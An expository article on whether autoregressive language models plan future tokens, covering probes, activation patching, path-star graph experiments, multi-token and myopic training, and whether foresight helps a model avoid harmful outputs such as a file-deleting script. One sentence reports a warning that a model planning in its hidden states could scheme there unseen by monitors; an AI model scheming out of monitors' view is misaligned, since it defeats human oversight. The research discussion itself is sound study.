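# Do language models plan ahead, and does it help make their outputs safe?

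## What planning ahead means for a model that writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Almost all of these models write from left to right, one small piece of text at a time, and choose each piece based on everything before it. This is usually called autoregressive language modelling, though Jurafsky and Martin (2025) also use the terms "causal" and "left-to-right" in *Speech and Language Processing*.

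An autoregressive language model writes each token before the next one exists and cannot change it afterward. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts human speakers, who predict words and sometimes whole sentences ahead, with language models, which use a fixed amount of computation on each token. Some of that computation may still concern later tokens, and researchers who looked for information about them inside models have sometimes found it. Whether this counts as planning, and whether it could help a model keep its answers safe, depends on how these models produce text.

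### From prompt to text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. One of Meta's Llama models needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets beginners look inside language models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines step by step. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer consists of attention, which carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Through attention, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

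After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again to produce the next one.

The one-way rule for attention has a consequence that matters a great deal here. Write h(i, k) for the hidden state at position i and layer k. In the notation of Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, slightly simplified,

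h(i, k) = F_k( h(1, k−1), h(2, k−1), …, h(i, k−1) ).

The formula includes nothing to the right of position i, so adding a token to the end of the text leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged. Whatever the model computed at the final question mark of a prompt is still available forty tokens into the answer, and each of those forty positions can use it through attention. A hidden state can therefore store information for later use.

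Training can also encourage the model to store information for later tokens in this way. During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier text (teacher forcing). As Rofin and colleagues explain, an error at a late position sends a correction back through attention to the earlier positions that fed it. The model can thus learn to compute something at position i that helps only with tokens after the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine call this pre-caching. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. In both cases the hidden states contain information about future tokens, but only pre-caching involves computation done specifically to help predict them.

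The information that a model's hidden states can hold about later tokens is also limited. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that tokens beyond the next one depend on both the prompt and what the model writes in the meantime. Suppose a model, under sampling, starts its answer with "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. Its hidden states before the first token are identical in both cases because the prompt is identical, so they cannot determine which answer it will give. They can encode a leaning or several possible continuations, but they allow a definite prediction only when the continuation is already nearly certain.

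### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", to which a natural ending is "an accountant". After "is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an", but the right choice depends on the word that comes one token later. Even if the model has already identified that word, its spelling is not a reliable guide, because the rule follows sound. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, give the standard examples of misleading spelling, "an hour" and "a university".

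The probability of "an" is really a sum over words that do not exist yet. If x is the text so far, then

P(an | x) = Σ P(an, w | x), taken over every next word w that begins with a vowel sound.

Suppose the text will continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% and "an auditor" 10%. A perfect predictor then gives "an" a probability of 70%. To reach that figure, it has to take into account which of the possible nouns begin with a vowel. Once it has written "an", it can no longer continue with "bookkeeper". This is the simplest case in which predicting the next token correctly requires some account of the token after it.

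A correct "an" still does not prove that the model had "accountant" in view. It might have picked up from its training text that "an" tends to follow talk of financial records, with no noun involved at any point. The two possibilities look the same from outside. To separate them, one has to find out whether the hidden state at "is" contains something that stands for "accountant", and whether removing it makes "an" less likely. (In the larger of the models they tested, Hanna and Ameisen found that it does.)

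### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen build their definition on this kind of test. A model that has received n tokens engages in latent planning if it holds a representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write t at a later position n + k, with k greater than 1 (forward planning). It must also cause the model to write a context that makes t fit (backward planning, since the influence runs from the goal back to the words that lead up to it). In the accountant example, k is 2 and the context is just the word "an".

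A model can meet one of the two conditions without the other. Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin as early as the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would still write "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital of Texas. In this case the model plans forward but not backward. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case that meets both conditions. They studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets, and found a representation of "rabbit" before the model began the line that was to end in that word. When they suppressed that representation, the words in the middle of the line changed along with the ending.

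Researchers don't all use these terms the same way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call it forward planning when an earlier position encodes some property of the goal. They require causation only for "successful" planning, in which the intermediate words must also make the goal more likely. They also distinguish implicit plans, which exist only in hidden states, from explicit plans, which the model writes out, for instance in its reasoning before an answer. "Latent" means much the same as "implicit". The stricter definition of forward planning is the better one to keep, because the looser one includes cases that people wouldn't want to call planning.

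An observer may be able to predict a model's output even if the model did not plan it, because planning depends on how the output is produced. Hanna and Ameisen use the example of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Anyone who sees it print 4 can predict that it will print 24 ten numbers later, and a classifier with access to the program's internal state could learn to predict this too. Yet the program needs only the last number and the rule "add two". It never represents 24 in advance or chooses an earlier number for the sake of a later one. A model that always writes the same token is even more predictable, and it does not plan either.

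### Tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of methods, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. Often it computes probabilities from a hidden state h with a single linear map and a softmax: softmax(Wh + b). If a probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the hidden state at that position contains the information in a form the probe can read, but the model may not use it. Sion (2026) stresses in *Before the Choice* that a probe's failure is evidence only about that probe on that dataset, and does not show that the information is absent.

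**Activation patching** intervenes on a model by replacing a hidden state in one run with one saved from another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves a hidden state, then substitutes it for the corresponding state while running the second. If the model now answers "Paris" where it would have answered "Rome", the saved state was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else, or in several places at once. The method has confusingly many names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention among others.

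**Steering** adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing it. To push a model from one rhyme to another, Maar and colleagues take the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply by 1.5 and add the result at a single token. They argue that if that position held nothing relevant to a word several tokens later, changing it could not predictably alter that word. This evidence is limited because the experimenter picks the strength of the push. A successful push shows that the model responds to such a vector, but it does not necessarily show that the model normally works that way.

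A **transcoder** is an auxiliary network that stands in for one of the model's MLPs and expresses the MLP's computation in terms of features, each of which should represent one recognisable concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Studying features gives much finer detail than patching a whole hidden state, but the transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, some concepts may have no feature of their own, and the names are human judgements.

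A **feature circuit** is a graph that links such features from the prompt to the output and shows how strongly each one raises or lowers the next. For example, one path runs from "financial records" through "accountant" to "an". The standard method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or injecting features in the original model. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published circuits come from these successful cases.

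These methods can give conflicting results, as they did in one of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then patched that token, replacing its hidden states at all layers with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the model still produced the original animal. So the information the probe read at the last token mostly did not determine the animal, though a plan could have been stored at another position, since the model could still draw on the rest of the prompt.

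### Three questions to ask of any finding

A claim that a model plans has to survive three questions:

1. Is the information there before the model writes the text in question?
2. Does the model use it?
3. Is it about the coming output, or only about the prompt?

A good probe can show whether information about a future word is present in a model's hidden state, but it takes an intervention to show whether the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) has useful terms for this difference. A position has a "planning-compatible" representation if a probe can read the future word from it unusually well. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its hidden state redirects the output. A model can have the first without the second. At the end of a line of verse, for example, attention may have gathered information about the word to rhyme with, but the model may later get that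 information from the word itself and not use the copy.

It is hard to tell whether a probe has found information about the prompt or about the output to come. Before the model writes anything, its hidden states depend only on the prompt, so in one sense all the information in them is about the prompt. If the prompt asks for a story about a fox, a probe can "predict" the fox in the answer simply by detecting it in the request. The usual safeguard is a prompt-only baseline, a predictor that is given the text of the prompt but not the hidden states. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of planning.

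In an example from Sion, a probe had to use a model's hidden states to identify the continuation of a route that the model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. The probe got 2.0% of the test pairs right, while a baseline that saw only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. Follow-up work also found that once a decoder can identify the chosen route, it may be able to name the other by elimination, even if the hidden states contain no trace of the model having considered it.

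A baseline can rule out only simple explanations, because a strong enough predictor that sees only the prompt (in the extreme, a second copy of the same model) would match any probe by recomputing the hidden states. Interventions help, but their location matters. Swapping the hidden state at "Colosseum" for the one at "Eiffel Tower" comes close to editing the question, so the changed answer isn't evidence of planning ahead. The accountant case is stronger evidence because the word "accountant" appears nowhere in that sentence, and the representation that affects "an" stands for a word the model has yet to write.

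### Where safety comes in

A model can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions by recognising that the prompt is dangerous, much as a spam filter recognises spam, without representing the answer it would otherwise have given. A probe might detect the coming refusal in the hidden states before the model writes its first token, and patching might confirm that the model uses the information the probe detects. These results would show how the model processes the prompt, but they would give no reason to expect it to foresee anything.

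Now suppose the user makes an innocent request for a script to free up disk space. The first thirty lines do no harm, but a design choice in line 3 means that line 40 will delete files the user needs. To avoid this by planning, the model must represent the later harm while it is writing line 3, and that representation must change line 3. This is forward and backward planning again, but at a horizon (the distance in tokens between the plan and the thing planned) of several hundred tokens instead of two. A model that can't plan that far ahead can only notice the problem when it reaches line 40. That may be good enough in a chat, where the model can stop and correct itself, but not when the earlier lines have already run.

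Planning further ahead would also carry a risk. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model that plans in its hidden states could scheme there too, without alerting the people or programs that monitor what it writes.

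## Theory: what next-token training can and cannot teach

A frequent objection to the idea that language models plan is that they only ever choose the next token. The chain rule of probability shows that this format alone rules nothing out. For a prompt x and any probability distribution over texts of T tokens,

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The distribution on the left can be of any kind, including one over detective novels whose writers chose the murderer before they started writing. Every factor on the right is a next-token prediction, so a program that computed all the factors correctly and drew one token at a time from them would write such novels as often as those writers do. Computing the factors correctly requires foresight, because the right probability for a word in chapter one depends on the last chapters that could follow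 from it, just as the right probability for "an" depended on nouns that the model had not yet written.

The chain rule guarantees that a suitable next-token predictor exists, but not that training will find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that critics tend to treat two separate concerns as one. The first is that mistakes may accumulate when a model generates text, because it generates each token from its own earlier tokens. The second concerns training with teacher forcing, where the model is given the true earlier tokens and may learn the wrong thing from them.

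### Errors that pile up

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pressed the worry about generation in a 2024 lecture. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert, had made versions of it by 2010. Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability e at every step. The probability that an answer of T tokens contains no wrong token is then

(1 − e)^T.

If e is 0.01, this comes to about 37% for 100 tokens, 13% for 200 and one in 23,000 for 1,000, so long answers seem very unlikely to be correct unless the error rate is tiny.

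The arithmetic is correct but rests on weak assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, but real errors cluster at a few difficult choices, and most other tokens are nearly certain. It also assumes that one wrong token makes the whole output a failure, even if the model later corrects the mistake. If a model with e = 0.01 corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.001, and the probability that a 100-token output has no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 90%.

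Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model with a small error rate e at every step has, in effect, learned a good plan and makes mistakes only in carrying it out. A separate program that checks the output and backtracks could correct those mistakes. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, which Bachmann and Nagarajan challenge.

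### One hard step

Their example is a path-finding task on what they call a path-star graph: several paths of equal length leave one centre, and a single one of them ends at the goal. Take three paths from a centre numbered 5:

- 5 → 8 → 2 → 9
- 5 → 1 → 7 → 4
- 5 → 3 → 6 → 0

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, then gives the start (5) and the goal (4). The correct answer is 5, 1, 7, 4. This is easy to solve by working backwards. The edge into 4 comes from 7, the edge into 7 comes from 1, and the edge into 1 comes from the centre (5), so the first step must be to 1. This is a minimal example of backward planning because the goal determines the first step.

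Under teacher forcing, the model predicts 1, 7 and 4 in turn after the 5, and is given the correct earlier nodes each time. Predicting 1 requires the goal, because three edges leave the centre and only the goal distinguishes them. Predicting 7 and 4 doesn't, because the model can look up the edge that starts at the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this look-up rule a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do sums but took its cues from its trainer.

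The rule is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, the later positions make no more errors. They therefore send no corrections back to the earlier positions, and the first node is left to be learned from its own errors alone. That is hard, because the model has to chain several look-ups and gets no credit for a chain with one faulty link. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four links, a learner without further hints would have 10,000 combinations to search. (The search is much shorter if the model is already inclined to repeat the same operation at every link.)

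When such a model has to answer without the revealed nodes, it picks one of the three neighbours at random, say 8, and then follows the edges correctly to 9. It succeeds one time in three, or one time in d when there are d paths.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows the percentage of test graphs solved by GPT-2 Large, a pretrained OpenAI model from 2019. Path lengths include the centre node.

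| Paths | Nodes per path | Chance | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Standard training never beat chance. A smaller attention-based model and Mamba, a design without attention, did no better. To check the explanation, the researchers made the models start at a random neighbour of the centre. In all but the largest graphs, the models then followed the path from that neighbour to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level failure on graphs of several sizes.

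Reversing the answer (to 4, 7, 1, 5) makes each step a single look-up, and GPT-2 Large then solves nearly every problem. So the network can trace a path backwards when the training text shows each step, but it fails to learn to do so from answers that run forwards.

As a remedy, Bachmann and Nagarajan propose "teacherless" training, which replaces the revealed nodes with a meaningless dummy token so that the model has to predict 1, 7 and 4 from the prompt alone. On several graphs, this raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from chance to nearly 100%. During training, the model learned to predict the later nodes first, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal. To get the first node right, such a model must have worked out the path in its hidden states before writing any of it, so the architecture can hold this kind of plan. But the method is unreliable. Accuracy was zero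 on the longest paths and on the graph with twenty paths, and the smaller models mostly could not fit even their training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that this carries over to ordinary text. They give the example of a story in which a character called Bob turns on his friend Alex and much later explains that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. A model in training reads the betrayal and the confession before it has to predict the explanation, so it can do so without planning. That leaves it little from which to learn that the betrayal was a set-up. They conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then make up explanations for them, but they did not test this or try the graph task on very large models.

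### What the failure depends on

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the conjecture rests on a freak case. The experiments used small attention-based models, trained from scratch on an endless supply of fresh graphs. The original task remained unlearnable even with nine nodes in total. Yet a number of small changes made it learnable, most of them with ordinary teacher forcing:

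- hiding some of the revealed nodes at random
- mixing paths of different lengths in the training data
- naming any node on the correct path as the target, instead of always the last one
- training on branching trees and testing on plain paths

Varying the target shows most clearly why these changes work. In the example above, finding the first node takes one look-up if the target is 7 and two if it is 4, and the second look-up repeats the first. The model learns a step on easy cases and reuses it on hard ones. The original task has no easy cases, because every graph is the same size and every target is at the end of a path. With the new targets, the shortcut is still available for all the later nodes, yet the model learns the first node, so the shortcut cannot be the whole cause of the failure.

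It is part of the cause, though. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replaced the star with a binary tree, where the path keeps branching, so the previous node is no longer enough to identify the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction had stayed at 50% accuracy on the two-path star but began to learn on the tree. Training them to predict several future tokens at once still gave better results.

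None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and only 3 of 20 runs with varied targets succeeded under settings closer to those of Bachmann and Nagarajan. In another experiment, the models first had to write out the first and last nodes of every path in pairs. They listed one set of nodes correctly but could not pair it with the other, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in tracing a path and has nothing to do with planning. This distinction matters less for safety than it may seem, because a model has to trace where an opening leads in order to choose it for that reason.

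The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Next-token training can fail to teach a simple plan when the training data contain a shortcut for predicting the later tokens and no easier versions of the early choice. Natural text is far more varied than path-star graphs and probably contains many easier versions of most choices, but nobody has measured how many.

### A plan two tokens long

A plan can also be learnable but require a lot of data. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the riddle must think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies. In their abstract version, each parent has many children, and the model must produce new triplets of the form (child, sibling, parent).

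The efficient method is to pick the parent first, without writing it, and then pick two of its children. With 10 parents and 100 children each, a model that works this way needs to learn 1,000 parent–child links. Teacher forcing removes the pressure to choose a parent in advance, because the model has already seen both children when it has to predict the parent and can name the one they share. The model then has to learn directly which children go together, which means learning about 100,000 pairs.

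Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. Adding the teacherless objective to the training of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter Google model, raised the score nearly fivefold on this task and a related one. The models trained only on the next token failed mainly by repeating training examples. Smaller attention-based models gained little or nothing from the change. In a trial on news summaries, the larger models wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality when trained with the teacherless objective, though not on every dataset.

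The paper presents this as a result about inefficiency, with a gap that should shrink as the data grow. Because large models are trained on so much text, this is reassuring for common patterns, but less so for rare ones. A script whose third line causes a deletion at line 40 is presumably rare in any training set, so the model may well learn to write line 3 from local patterns, without taking the later deletion into account.

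### Giving the model more to predict

If next-token targets reward foresight too weakly, the obvious response is to change the targets. In multi-token prediction, the model uses its hidden state h_t at position t to predict a block of k tokens at once. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, write the objective as

P(x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+k} | x_1, …, x_t) = P(x_{t+1} | h_t) · … · P(x_{t+k} | h_t).

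Every factor depends on h_t alone, which forces information about later tokens into that one hidden state. The drawback is that no factor is conditioned on the other predicted tokens. If an answer might begin with "Yes" or "No", the prediction for its fifth token is a blend of the two cases. Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, as an example of this approach.

The benefits on real tasks depend on scale. *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (Mai, Cornille and Moens, 2024) says that a team led by Fabian Gloeckle reported gains of up to 17% on coding tasks in 2024, but only with large-scale training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods that add future tokens to the targets made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Training the model to predict its own next hidden state avoided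 this problem, and the resulting models were the best of those compared at predicting up to 20 tokens ahead.

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) edits the training data and leaves the training objective almost unchanged. The researchers copy a piece of the later text, put it between two special markers and insert it just before a difficult choice. In the path-finding task, the inserted piece is a stretch of the correct path beyond the first node. The model trains on a mixture of edited and unedited examples. After training, it can answer directly or first write its own goal between the markers.

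On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of length 5, models with standard training scored 50%, 20% and 5%. Adding goal tokens to the training data raised all three scores to 100%, even when the models answered directly, so the edited data taught them a plan they could carry out without writing it down. On graphs with two paths of length 10, models that answered directly still scored about 50%. The better version of the method reached 91% when the model wrote its own goal first, so the longer path apparently required an explicit plan.

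Mai and colleagues tried a coarser target, closer to a summary of what comes next. They sorted the sentences of Wikipedia articles into clusters by content and trained a separate planner to predict the clusters of the coming sentences. A small language model then used these predictions when choosing its next token. The model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better) was 25.56 when the planner looked one sentence ahead, 25.35 for five sentences and 25.32 for ten.

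The last of these differences is about a tenth of one percent. Mai and colleagues attribute the flattening to uncertainty about distant text, and a better planner or a larger model might gain more. Still, the figures suggest that next-token training gives little reward for a rough idea of what comes six to ten sentences later, and that a model with limited capacity would benefit more from learning other things.

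### The value of the future

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) work out what a perfect next-token predictor would have to contain. An energy-based model assigns one score R to a complete text and makes the text's probability proportional to exp(R). Such a model looks ahead by construction because it scores whole texts, but sampling a text from it requires, in principle, comparing all possible texts.

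Let R be a sum of scores r, one for each token. Write s for the text so far, y for a candidate next token and s + y for the text with y appended. An autoregressive model gives exactly the same probabilities as the energy-based one if it scores each candidate by

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y), summed over all y.

The score r covers what the token contributes immediately. The term V covers everything that could come after it, so a candidate that leads to many high-scoring texts gets a high V. For the token that ends the text, the V term drops out. This correspondence holds in both directions, so every autoregressive model is also an energy-based model.

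Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum when they train on the same data. This result implies that teacher forcing has the right target. They infer that failures like the one on the path-star graph come from the difficulty of reaching the minimum. In experiments with very small vocabularies and short texts, where exact calculation is possible, both kinds of model reached the same loss by almost the same route.

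The proof treats q as an unlimited table with a separate entry for every possible text so far. A real network must approximate V from that text alone, with a fixed amount of computation per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens, so no network can add them up one by one. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this double burden on q. Their disagreement with Bachmann and Nagarajan is smaller than it looks, because both groups accept that the right predictor exists and that training may miss it. They differ over whether to blame the objective or the search.

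### Learning from its own answers

All of these arguments concern models that learn from text somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes complete answers of its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of all the leading models now apply it after next-token training.

Training a model on its own answers removes the revealed tokens. In the path-finding example, a model that starts with 8 arrives at 9 and scores zero, even if it followed every edge correctly. The score depends entirely on the first node, which teacher forcing failed to teach. The compounding-error argument also changes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that a model trained by teacher forcing never learns to handle errors that compound, whereas one trained on its own answers is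 trained on its own mistakes too and can learn to recover from them. They also name two drawbacks of training on answers that a program can check: each answer yields only a single number, and the model's probabilities become less reliable.

However, an incentive to plan does not make planning learnable. In the table above, GPT-2 Large stayed at chance even when its only task was to predict the first node and training supplied the correct node every time. Scoring the finished path as one or zero gives the model no more information than that, so reinforcement learning alone would probably not enable the same model to solve the same graphs. A model that can write out its reasoning can instead trace the path backwards in text before it answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the score, so a model's success after such training does not prove that its hidden states contain a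 plan.

The energy-based view gives this kind of training an exact form. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for departing from the original model, p_ref. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Blondel and colleagues give the ideal solution:

p*(y | x) is proportional to p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)).

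An energy-based model scores each complete answer y. Reinforcement learning trains a model that writes one token at a time to approximate it. The ideal next-token probabilities then contain a term, V, that reflects the scores of finished answers, including any penalty for harm.

### What pays for foresight about harm

These results leave it possible for a next-token model to foresee the harm its answer will do, but next-token training gives it no direct incentive to foresee that harm or avoid it. In the script from the previous section, a design choice in line 3 leads to the deletion of needed files at line 40. A model trained on such a script is rewarded for predicting line 3 as the programmer wrote it. Foreseeing the deletion helps with that only if programmers whose scripts end badly tend to write line 3 differently. By line 40, the model has seen the first 39 lines and can predict the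 deletion without having planned for it. It is also rewarded for predicting the deletion correctly, so training would give even a model with perfect foresight no reason to avoid it.

A reward for harmless scripts changes this, and the formula for p* shows by how much. Suppose the original model chooses between designs A and B with equal probability. Of its scripts with design A, 90% go on to delete needed files, while design B is always safe. Let the penalty for deletion be so large that harmful scripts get no weight. Design A then keeps a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and design B keeps 0.5, so the penalty for deleting files at line 40 lowers the ideal model's probability of choosing A at line 3 from 50% to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

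But a model can earn the same reward without any foresight. It could keep choosing A half the time and learn to write something other than the deletion when it reaches line 40, so it would never cause harm either. Only the penalty for departing from the original model distinguishes the two strategies. That penalty is about 0.60 for the model that plans and 1.15 for the one that avoids the deletion only at line 40. If developers give it little weight, training favors foresight only weakly. All of this assumes that the scorer notices the deletion, which a rater who only reads the script may not.

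If each line instead runs as soon as the model writes it, and line 3 does irreversible harm, the reward favours only a model that wrote a different line 3.

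## Training experiments: do models compute for later tokens on purpose?

Next-token training can reward a model for computation that helps only at later tokens, because corrections from those tokens travel back through attention to earlier ones. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine tested how much small models depend on that reward by removing it and training them again. Here, "on purpose" means that training shaped a computation for its later use, not that the model intends anything.

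### Cutting the signal from later tokens

A model uses the same weights at every position, but its training signal can be split up by position. Write g(i, j) for the adjustment to the weights, as used at position i, that would lower the loss (the prediction error) at position j. The full training signal for a text is then

G = Σ g(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≤ j.

The terms with i = j train each position to predict its own next token. The terms with i < j train position i to be useful to a later position j, which encourages pre-caching. Wu, Morris and Levine found that in Pythia-410M, an open research model, the i = j terms outweighed the i < j terms throughout training.

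Their "myopic" training deletes every term with i < j. A myopic model can still read all the earlier hidden states through attention, but no position gets credit for helping a later one. Anything useful that a later position finds there is a breadcrumb, left over from predicting the next token. The cost of doing without pre-caching is the myopia gap:

myopia gap = L(myopic) − L(ordinary),

where L is the average loss of the best model that each kind of training can produce. A gap near zero means that breadcrumbs are enough. The gap depends on both the architecture and the data, so the same network can have a large gap on one kind of text and almost none on another.

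### A task that requires preparation

To check that the method can detect pre-caching, the researchers built a task that is very hard without it. The model reads a series of random numbers, each with a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. On tails, it must repeat the current number x. On heads, it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers.

A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer computes the sine of the current number at every position and its second layer adds up the ten stored sines when the coin shows heads. Without the stored sines, it must compute ten fast-oscillating functions at once in a single layer, which is too much for a small model.

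With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that a given sine will never be used, but the model still learned to compute it under ordinary training. The ordinary model's normalised loss was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes showed that after the first layer, each hidden state contained the sine of its own number but not those of earlier numbers, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because x and sin(10x) are almost completely uncorrelated in these data.

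### Much less of it in ordinary text

The researchers then trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million short text passages. The cross-entropy below is the average loss per token, and the perplexities are calculated from it.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |
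| Myopic, but reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 | 26.0 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone, which leaves a myopia gap of 0.12. On a long sample from a book, the myopic model was slightly better at the start of each window, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

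The model in the last row of the table benefits from everything the ordinary model stored for later use but stores nothing for later itself. It does only 0.02 better than the ordinary model, so pre-caching reduces GPT-2's accuracy on the current token very little. Wu, Morris and Levine conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap widened with size, and they judge pre-caching to be no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This is the paper's most suggestive result about today's far larger models, but it is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison. Training the larger Pythia models from scratch would have taken too much data, so the researchers fine-tuned finished models, which may have already learned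 to pre-cache during ordinary training. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each model recovered after myopic fine-tuning disrupted any pre-caching it had learned.

The gap was much larger in arithmetic. GPT-2 models trained to multiply numbers correctly computed 99% of four-digit by eight-digit products after ordinary training and 26% after myopic training. In another test, the researchers padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict and carry no information. The padding helped the ordinary model but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products from 39% to 5%. Apparently the ordinary model used the extra positions to work on the answer.

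All the text experiments used 64-token passages, so they could not have detected preparation for anything further away. If a design choice in line 3 of a script matters at line 40, the distance between them is well outside that range.

### Follow-up work

Rofin and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication, training very small models on simple children's stories, again in pieces of 64 tokens. Myopic training gave a loss of 3.29 and ordinary training 2.53. The gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, although these models are smaller, which does not fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with size.

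The two studies used different texts and seem to have cut the signal in different places. Wu, Morris and Levine cut it at the hidden states, so the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention still learn from later errors. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting it after those weights are applied, so the weights can learn only from each position's attention to itself. This restricts learning more, which may explain some of the larger gap.

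Pre-caching did not seem to matter for grammar, since probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. It did contribute to a feature that tracks how far into the story a passage comes.

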